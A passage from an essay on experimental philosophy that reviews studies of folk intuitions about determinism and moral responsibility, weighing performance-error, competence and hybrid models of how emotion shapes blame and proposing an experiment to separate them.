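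### One view, two or none

If people held a single view that misunderstanding or emotion sometimes concealed, we might expect most of them to settle on the same answer once they noticed the conflict. In the most direct test of this, Nichols and Knobe's adjudication study, 19 students split ten to nine between the general claim and the claim that Bill is responsible. With so few students, the true share for either claim could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. The students also had to choose one claim, so we can't tell whether some of them were drawn to both. Nichols and Knobe also didn't ask whether the students thought that wants have any effect in Universe A, or that Bill could have done otherwise.

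In *Do People Understand Determinism?*, Sam Murray (not the Dylan Murray who worked with Nahmias), Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer tested for three misunderstandings of determinism. They gave each of 556 people one of seven descriptions of determinism that other researchers had used. Participants counted as making the bypassing error if they agreed that the act was not up to the agent, or that it makes no sense to say he made his own choice. They counted as fatalists if they agreed that he would have done it no matter what he tried to do. They counted as making the intrusion error if they agreed that he might have chosen differently even if everything before his decision had been exactly the same.

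| Description | Bypassing | Fatalism | Intrusion | All three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universe A | 85% | 97% | 56% | 39% |
| Supercomputer | 58% | 75% | 67% | 38% |
| All seven descriptions | 69% | 82% | 55% | 34% |

Only 16 of the 556 participants avoided all three errors. This figure probably exaggerates the confusion, because an incompatibilist who understands determinism might still say that an inevitable choice isn't really the agent's own. Murray and colleagues reply that answers to the bypassing questions closely matched answers to a statement that the agent's wants and beliefs have no effect, but Björnsson disputes the meaning of that kind of statement. The fatalism figure is also hard to reconcile with Feltz and Millan's finding that people overall distinguish fatalism from determinism.

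The errors were related to the answers as both sides would expect. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who made the bypassing error but not the intrusion error gave responsibility an average rating of 3.6. Those who made neither error gave it 5.4, about the same as those who imported chance. This favours Cova's view that people who understand determinism tend to be compatibilists about responsibility. But the group that made neither error rated free will at only 4.2, close to the midpoint, and many of them had presumably made the fatalism error.

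Knobe thinks that researchers have drawn the wrong lesson from results like these. Participants do make extreme claims about deterministic universes, for example that someone in one could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist it. Knobe thinks these answers show what people really believe, though many philosophers of action would call them a mistake and look for a clearer description of determinism. He compares them with a survey in which some respondents say that abortion sends the soul of the fetus to hell. A researcher who thought this was false should still record it rather than reword the questions until people stopped saying it.

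The comparison is partly persuasive, because a false belief about determinism is still a belief. But someone studying opinions about abortion would also want to know whether those respondents would still oppose it if they stopped believing in hell. Similarly, if people deny responsibility in Universe A only because they falsely believe that wants have no effect there, it is unclear whether they would blame someone for an inevitable act once they gave up that belief. So Knobe's argument does not avoid the dispute about which judgement comes first.

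In a comment on Knobe's article, Sam Murray objected that the answers are inconsistent as well as extreme. In one study, a fair number of participants agreed that a man would act as he did no matter what, that it made no sense to say he had made his own choice, and that there was at least a slight chance he could have chosen otherwise. Murray concluded that people without philosophical training have no concept of determinism, and so no view about whether it rules out responsibility. He thinks ordinary people clearly have a concept of love, probably have no concept of nuclear fission, and fall somewhere in between on socialism.

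Knobe took the inconsistent answers as a sign that ordinary people have the same conflicting intuitions as philosophers, who differ mainly in being puzzled by the conflict and spending years trying to resolve it. Murray conceded that inconsistent answers do not by themselves show that people lack a concept, and Knobe said he was open to either interpretation.

The two interpretations make different predictions. If people have two stable intuitions, particular features of a question should bring out the same one each time, and the contrast between the general question and the story about Bill has been replicated. If people have no concept of determinism, their answers should shift with small changes in wording and procedure, and there is some evidence of this too. In Utah, 14 per cent said that someone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible. Murray and colleagues left out the word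 "fully" and used a scale instead of a yes-or-no question, and 51 per cent of their participants agreed that people there could be morally responsible. Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves (2020), in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, told participants explicitly that a man in a determined universe could have acted differently only if something earlier had been different, and most answers were incompatibilist. Murray and colleagues' participants leaned towards compatibilist answers about much the same story.

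If Murray is right, this counts most against the performance error model, because people would have no incompatibilist theory for emotion to interfere with. The affective and concrete competence models would lose only their explanation of the abstract answers, since on both, people judge Bill without considering determinism. Knobe's interpretation is also hard to reconcile with the performance error model, because someone who has both intuitions can blame or excuse Bill without departing from her own view.

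## The hybrid model, in which emotion is both part of competence and a source of error

Misunderstandings of determinism probably explain some but not all of the conflicting answers about responsibility, so it still matters how emotion affects judgements of someone like Bill. Nichols and Knobe thought it especially plausible that emotion helps people judge responsibility but sometimes misleads them.

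### A poem by a friend

Nichols and Knobe use an example to explain how people can need emotion for a kind of judgement and still sometimes judge badly because of it. A woman has to decide which of several poems are moving, and then discovers that her best friend wrote one of them. She has to feel something to do the job, because whether a poem is moving depends on the feelings it arouses. Her feelings about the poems are therefore part of her competence, but her affection for her friend is not, and it may lead her to call a dull poem moving.

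On Nichols and Knobe's hybrid model, people's normal competence with responsibility depends on emotion, but emotion also biased the students in Utah towards compatibilist answers. Nichols and Knobe credit the philosopher Jesse Prinz with suggesting this combination. They add that the competence would still be incompatibilist, so the students who blamed Bill failed to apply it correctly. Kimbrough treats the hybrid as the performance error model with a concession added. This seems right, because the simple models differ mainly on whether the students who blamed Bill were judging as people normally do, and the hybrid gives the same answer as the performance error model, that they were not.

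Nichols and Knobe do not explain how a competence that depends on emotion could treat determinism as an excuse, but there is a possible explanation. A man whose colleague misses their lunch is annoyed until he hears that her train broke down. If inevitability excuses people in the same way, a student would feel some indignation at Mark's tax fraud, remember that his decision had to happen in Universe A, and find that the indignation fades. Her horror at Bill's fire would be too strong to fade, so she would blame him as if his decision had not been inevitable.

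Nichols and Knobe also mention other hybrids without developing them. People might judge responsibility with a module that emotion sometimes disturbs, or with one that uses emotion as an input, so that a student's anger would count alongside the fact that Bill knew what he was doing. The first version fits the later evidence rather well, because studies have continued to find a gap between answers to abstract and concrete questions but little effect of emotion. The module would produce most of the compatibilist answers about Bill, and anger would add a few. But if the module had no information about determinism, people's competence would be compatibilist, which is the opposite of what Nichols and Knobe conclude. The second version is harder to reconcile with the finding that dementia patients in Paris blamed Bill as readily as healthy people did, if those patients really felt little about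 the fire.

### The evidence for each part of the model

The case for the hybrid starts from evidence that people need emotion to make moral judgements. Nichols and Knobe cite psychopaths and other people with emotional deficits, who sometimes give bizarre answers to moral questions. Kimbrough, who argues that emotion plays a larger role than they claim, adds brain-imaging studies in which emotional centres are active during moral judgement. He also cites the primatologist Frans de Waal, who thinks that human moral judgement is built on emotional reactions we share with other primates, and that we should explain similar abilities in related species in similar ways. Other primates have no theories of responsibility, so our judgements about particular cases probably don't depend on theories either.

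Brain imaging alone cannot show whether emotion produces a judgement or only accompanies it. De Waal's argument, if it works, has an implication that is inconsistent with the hybrid model. A chimpanzee's anger at a thief presumably takes no account of whether the theft was inevitable, so a human competence of the same kind would be compatibilist. None of this evidence concerns determinism.

Nichols and Knobe then need evidence that emotion can distort judgements of responsibility. They cite students who judged careless strangers more harshly after watching a film of a bully. Finally, they need to show that emotion distorted the answers about a deterministic universe, and they rely on the difference between students' answers about the tax cheat and the rapist.

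The evidence that people need emotion to judge comes mostly from people whose emotions are permanently unusual, while the evidence that emotion distorts judgement comes from people in a passing emotional state. According to Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, there is very little evidence that lasting emotional traits and passing states affect moral judgement in comparable ways. So both findings could be correct without showing that healthy adults need emotion each time they judge someone.

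### Why strong emotion is not in itself an error

In "An Experimental Philosophy Manifesto", Knobe and Nichols wrote that an intuition formed in a jealous rage is less trustworthy than one formed after calm thought. Kimbrough replies that reading about an imaginary murderer is not much like being in a jealous rage, and that the strength of an emotion is the wrong test of whether it distorts judgement. A reader who weeps hard at a sad poem and calls it moving has made no mistake, but even a mild fondness for the poet could mislead her.

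Kimbrough's moral example is a parent who thinks his child is innocent of a crime despite strong evidence of guilt. The error is easy to explain, because love for a child has no bearing on whether the child did it. Kimbrough argues that anyone who alleges a performance error must similarly explain how the emotion interferes with judgement. He doesn't think there is such an explanation in Bill's case. The students had no personal connection with Bill, and their anger was the sort people ordinarily feel when they blame someone.

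This objection exposes a weakness in the comparison with the poem. The woman judging the poems has feelings about both the poems and her friend, and only her feelings about her friend are out of place. A student judging Bill has only one relevant feeling, horror at what he did, and the hybrid model requires that feeling both to be part of her competence and to interfere with it.

The same emotion can be both part of competence and a source of error. Fear of an oncoming lorry helps a driver brake in time, but if that fear becomes panic, he may freeze at the wheel. The panic is an error because it stops him from doing what he would normally do to avoid a crash. A defender of the hybrid model could say that horror at Bill's crime is like panic, but would need evidence that the horrified student has also stopped doing something she normally does.

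### Disgust at an ordinary word

Interference is easiest to recognise when the emotion comes from something irrelevant. Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, used hypnosis in two experiments to attach disgust to a word. They told 64 highly hypnotisable people, under hypnosis, that they would feel a brief pang of disgust whenever they read "take", or for half the groups "often", and that they would forget the instruction. The participants then read six stories about acts such as shoplifting and bribery and rated how wrong each act was. Each story had two versions with the same meaning but slightly different wording. In one, a congressman "will take bribes from" the tobacco lobby, and in the other he "is often bribed by" it.

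Each person read three stories containing the word that disgusted them and three containing the other word. The researchers analysed the answers of the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction. On average, these people rated the acts 73.9 out of 100 for wrongness when the story contained the word that disgusted them and 64.7 when it contained the other word.

The second experiment added a story with no wrongdoing, in which Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. The average wrongness rating was 2.7 among participants whose word was missing from the story and 14.0 among those whose word was in it. One participant wrote of Dan, "It just seems like he's up to something." The disgust did not significantly change participants' views of related things that the stories did not present as wrong, such as shopping malls, so it had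 not simply put them in a bad mood.

Kimbrough borrows Prinz's explanation of why these judgements are errors. Prinz thinks that disgust has a proper role in moral judgement, as a response to acts that seem to violate the natural order, such as incest. The word "often" does not violate the natural order, so disgust at it should not affect a verdict. Kimbrough does not insist on Prinz's theory of disgust, but he argues that one needs some theory of what an emotion is for before one can say that it has interfered with a judgement. He also notes that the disgust in this experiment was mild, so an emotion need not be strong to cause an error.

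The experiment illustrates interference better than it shows how much emotion can do. May (2014), in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, points out that all the participants were unusually easy to hypnotise, and that the word made a statistically significant difference to the ratings of only two of the six stories in the first experiment and one of the seven in the second. A rating of 14 out of 100 still means that Dan did nothing wrong. By May's calculation, only about a fifth of the disgusted participants rated Dan above 15, and just two gave him a high rating. Disgust made people harsher but usually didn't change their verdict, whereas the hybrid model requires emotion to turn "not responsible" into "responsible".

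The pooled experiments on incidental disgust cast doubt even on whether it makes ratings harsher. The introduction to *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* calls it unclear whether such effects are replicable and whether they are specific to disgust.

### Looking for interference in anger at the act itself

The source of anger at Bill cannot show that the anger is an error, because the source is the act that the students have to judge. Better evidence of error would be that angry people ignore something they normally take into account, as the panicking driver does.

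Goldberg and colleagues found a possible sign of this among the students who thought the attacker had escaped punishment. After controlling for anger, the link between how intentional these students judged a harm and how much punishment they wanted fell from 0.43 to 0.26, where 0 means no link. Among those who thought he had been punished, it hardly changed (0.60 against 0.57). With so few students, the fall could be due to chance, but it is the right kind of evidence. If it holds up, these students had partly stopped considering whether people meant harm.

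Even then, we could not be certain that they had made an error. Goldberg and colleagues remark that carrying anger over to a new case is inappropriate by most legal standards, which require us to judge each case on its merits. But they also think that people may use blame to uphold social norms, in which case it makes sense to be stricter after a wrong has gone unpunished. Their students' harshness towards the valet might then be part of how blame normally works. So we need a theory of what blame is for even to classify anger from an unrelated source as interference.

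The same difficulty arises in research by Clark and colleagues on good and bad acts. They suspected that outrage makes people overlook relevant details, whereas the warm feelings that a good act arouses let them consider more. They found that how much free will people attributed to bad acts depended mainly on their outrage, their wish to punish and how serious they thought the crime was. Judgements about good acts also depended on how much willpower the act took and whether a reward would be useful. But the usefulness of a reward has no obvious bearing on whether the act was free, so considering it could be a different kind of mistake.

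The story of the magic book suggests that horror does not generally stop people from accepting excuses. Andow and Cova's participants presumably found it upsetting that John killed his wife, yet most of them excused him because the book had forced him to do it. This makes it less likely that anger is what stops people from treating inevitability as an excuse. Defenders of the hybrid model could reply that force is a vivid excuse, and that angry people forget an abstract one like determinism more easily. They would then have to show that people regarded determinism as an excuse before they became angry.

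Researchers have faced the same choice over the company chairman whose plan harms the environment. In 2010, Knobe distinguished two explanations of why people's moral views affect whether they call the harm intentional. Either something interferes with a competence that does not involve morality, or moral considerations are part of the competence itself. He preferred the second, but in 2007 he and Nichols had preferred interference as the explanation of people's answers about Bill. These positions are consistent, because people's answer about Universe A in general conflicts with their answer about Bill, while there is no equally clear conflict about the chairman. But the conflict does not show which of the two answers departs from people's competence, if either does.

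### The reverse hybrid, in which calm people make the error

Kimbrough remarks that the students who excused the tax cheat could be the ones in error. One reason to think so is that if people need emotion to make moral judgements, too little of it should produce strange ones, as seems to happen in patients with damage to the emotional centres of the brain. He does not develop the idea, but it leads to a second hybrid model, in which errors come from too little emotion rather than too much, as in the model Nichols and Knobe favour.

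On this reverse hybrid, people judge responsibility through emotion, using a compatibilist competence. When a wrong is too mild to arouse much feeling, or a question mentions no wrong at all, that competence doesn't engage properly, and people fall back on an incompatibilist theory they would otherwise ignore.

The reverse hybrid explains the Utah results about as well as the original. The students felt little about Mark, so they relied on their theory, which implies that he is responsible in Universe B but not in Universe A. Most of those who read about the rape reacted emotionally and held Bill responsible in either universe, although fewer did so in Universe A. To explain the students who did not hold him responsible there, a defender would have to say that they reacted too weakly, just as Nichols and Knobe have to say that they were not angry enough to make the error.

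McCormick also ranks judgements about concrete, emotional cases above the rest, but she ranks them by how good they are as evidence about responsibility, while the reverse hybrid concerns which judgements express people's competence.

The main difficulty for the reverse hybrid is that much everyday blame is fairly calm. People hold each other responsible for broken promises and late rent without being appalled, and it would be odd if their competence failed in all these cases. A defender could say that slight irritation is normally enough to engage this competence, and that an imaginary tax cheat does not arouse even that. The explanation then depends on a very small difference between slight irritation and no feeling at all.

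### An experiment that could separate the models

Feigenson and Park's (2006) review of research on blame in law, *Emotions and Attributions of Legal Responsibility and Blame*, distinguishes integral emotion, which comes from the matter a person is judging, from incidental emotion, which comes from something else. Emotion might change how people process information, tilt their judgement in its own direction, or act as a cue to the right decision. Integral and incidental anger might have different effects, so a good test of the hybrid models should vary them separately.

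Suppose half the participants read about a man who beats up a stranger in Universe A, and the other half read about the same attack in Universe B. To vary integral anger, the researchers describe the same injuries either in the dry language of a police report or in upsetting detail. Both versions state the man's motive, because this may make readers less likely to think that desires have no effect in Universe A. To vary incidental anger, the researchers first show half of each group a film of a bully who escapes punishment and the other half a film of moving shapes. Participants then rate the man's responsibility on a scale, which can show differences that a yes-or-no question would hide, and report how angry they are.

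The table shows what each model predicts about how responsible people will think he is.

| Model | Calm people, Universe A | Upsetting description | Film of the bully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance error | Much less than in B | Raises ratings in A, little change in B | Raises ratings in A, little change in B |
| Affective competence | Same as in B | Raises ratings equally in A and B, or not at all if a slight reaction is enough | Small equal rise in A and B, or none |
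| Concrete competence | Same as in B | No effect | No effect |
| Nichols and Knobe's hybrid | Much less than in B | Raises ratings in both, more in A | Raises ratings mainly in A |
| Reverse hybrid | Much less than in B | Raises ratings in both, more in A | Little or no effect |

The two hybrids make different predictions only about the film. If anger prevents people from applying an incompatibilist criterion, it should do so whether it comes from the film or the assault. On the reverse hybrid, anger at a bully in a film should not help anyone judge the assault competently, because it is not a response to the assault. This second prediction is uncertain, because participants might mistake leftover anger from the film for anger at the man, much as Wheatley and Haidt's participants mistook disgust at a word for disgust at Dan. The film could then engage the compatibilist competence by accident.

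Adding an ordinary excuse would make the test stronger. Some participants could read that the man injured the stranger accidentally when he slipped on a wet floor. If anger interferes with how people apply their criteria, angry participants should excuse him less readily than calm ones. If anger is how competent people judge, angry participants should still accept the accident as an excuse and disregard only determinism.

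No published study appears to have varied both kinds of emotion in both universes. The 30 studies that Feltz and Cova pooled examined how upsetting the case was in a deterministic universe, and the studies of the bully and the attacker examined incidental anger in our own. Clark and colleagues came close when they studied why people give compatibilist answers, but they looked mainly at the wish to hold people responsible and did not compare sources of anger.

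The experiment would also need a large sample. If the film's effect were as small as the one found for incidental disgust (d = 0.11), detecting it reliably in Universe A alone would take about 1,300 people who had seen the film and 1,300 who had not. Showing that the film had this effect in Universe A and none in Universe B would take about 10,000 people in all. Anger from an unpunished crime may have a larger effect than disgust, in which case the experiment would need considerably fewer people.

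### Results that the hybrid could not explain

Because the hybrid model gives emotion two roles, it can explain many different results after the fact. If an upsetting description raises responsibility ratings in both universes, the increase can be attributed to emotion's normal role in competence. If it raises them only in Universe A, the increase can be attributed to error. If it makes no difference, the explanation can be that even the dry description aroused enough emotion to engage people's competence and neither description aroused enough to disrupt it. Researchers could avoid this problem by deciding beforehand which emotions belong to competence and when they start to interfere, but Nichols and Knobe do not.

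However, their hybrid rules out some results. If it is right, calm people should treat determinism as an excuse for a particular person. Most participants in the 2009 replication did, but Feltz and Millan's participants leaned towards holding even a tax cheat responsible in a deterministic world. Patients who feel little should also blame Bill less than healthy people do, because they lack the feeling that blame normally requires and have no strong emotion to stop them from treating determinism as an excuse. Contrary to what either hybrid implies, the patients in Paris blamed him just as much, though they may still have been capable of horror.

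The small measured effect of emotion mainly weakens the claim that emotion produced the compatibilist answers. In the original experiment, 64 per cent of those asked about the rapist held him responsible in Universe A, against 23 per cent of those asked about the tax cheat. If both groups had the same criteria and emotion only pushed people towards blame, about two thirds of those who held the rapist responsible (41 of every 64) did so because of the extra emotion. The pooled studies imply roughly 55 per cent for upsetting cases against 45 for mild ones, so the extra emotion would account for fewer than one in five compatibilist answers about upsetting cases. This may be an underestimate, because even a mild case can arouse some anger, and some groups, such as extraverts, may be more susceptible.

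So the hybrid can keep its claim that emotion sometimes leads people to misapply their criteria, but it needs another explanation for most of the answers that Nichols and Knobe regarded as errors. The reverse hybrid has a similar problem. If calm and upset people usually give the same answer, lack of emotion cannot explain why most calm people excuse someone. The reverse hybrid may better explain answers to the general question about Universe A, which gives people nobody to react to. But then the important difference is whether people have a particular wrongdoer to judge, and the concrete competence model explains the effect of that difference without emotion.
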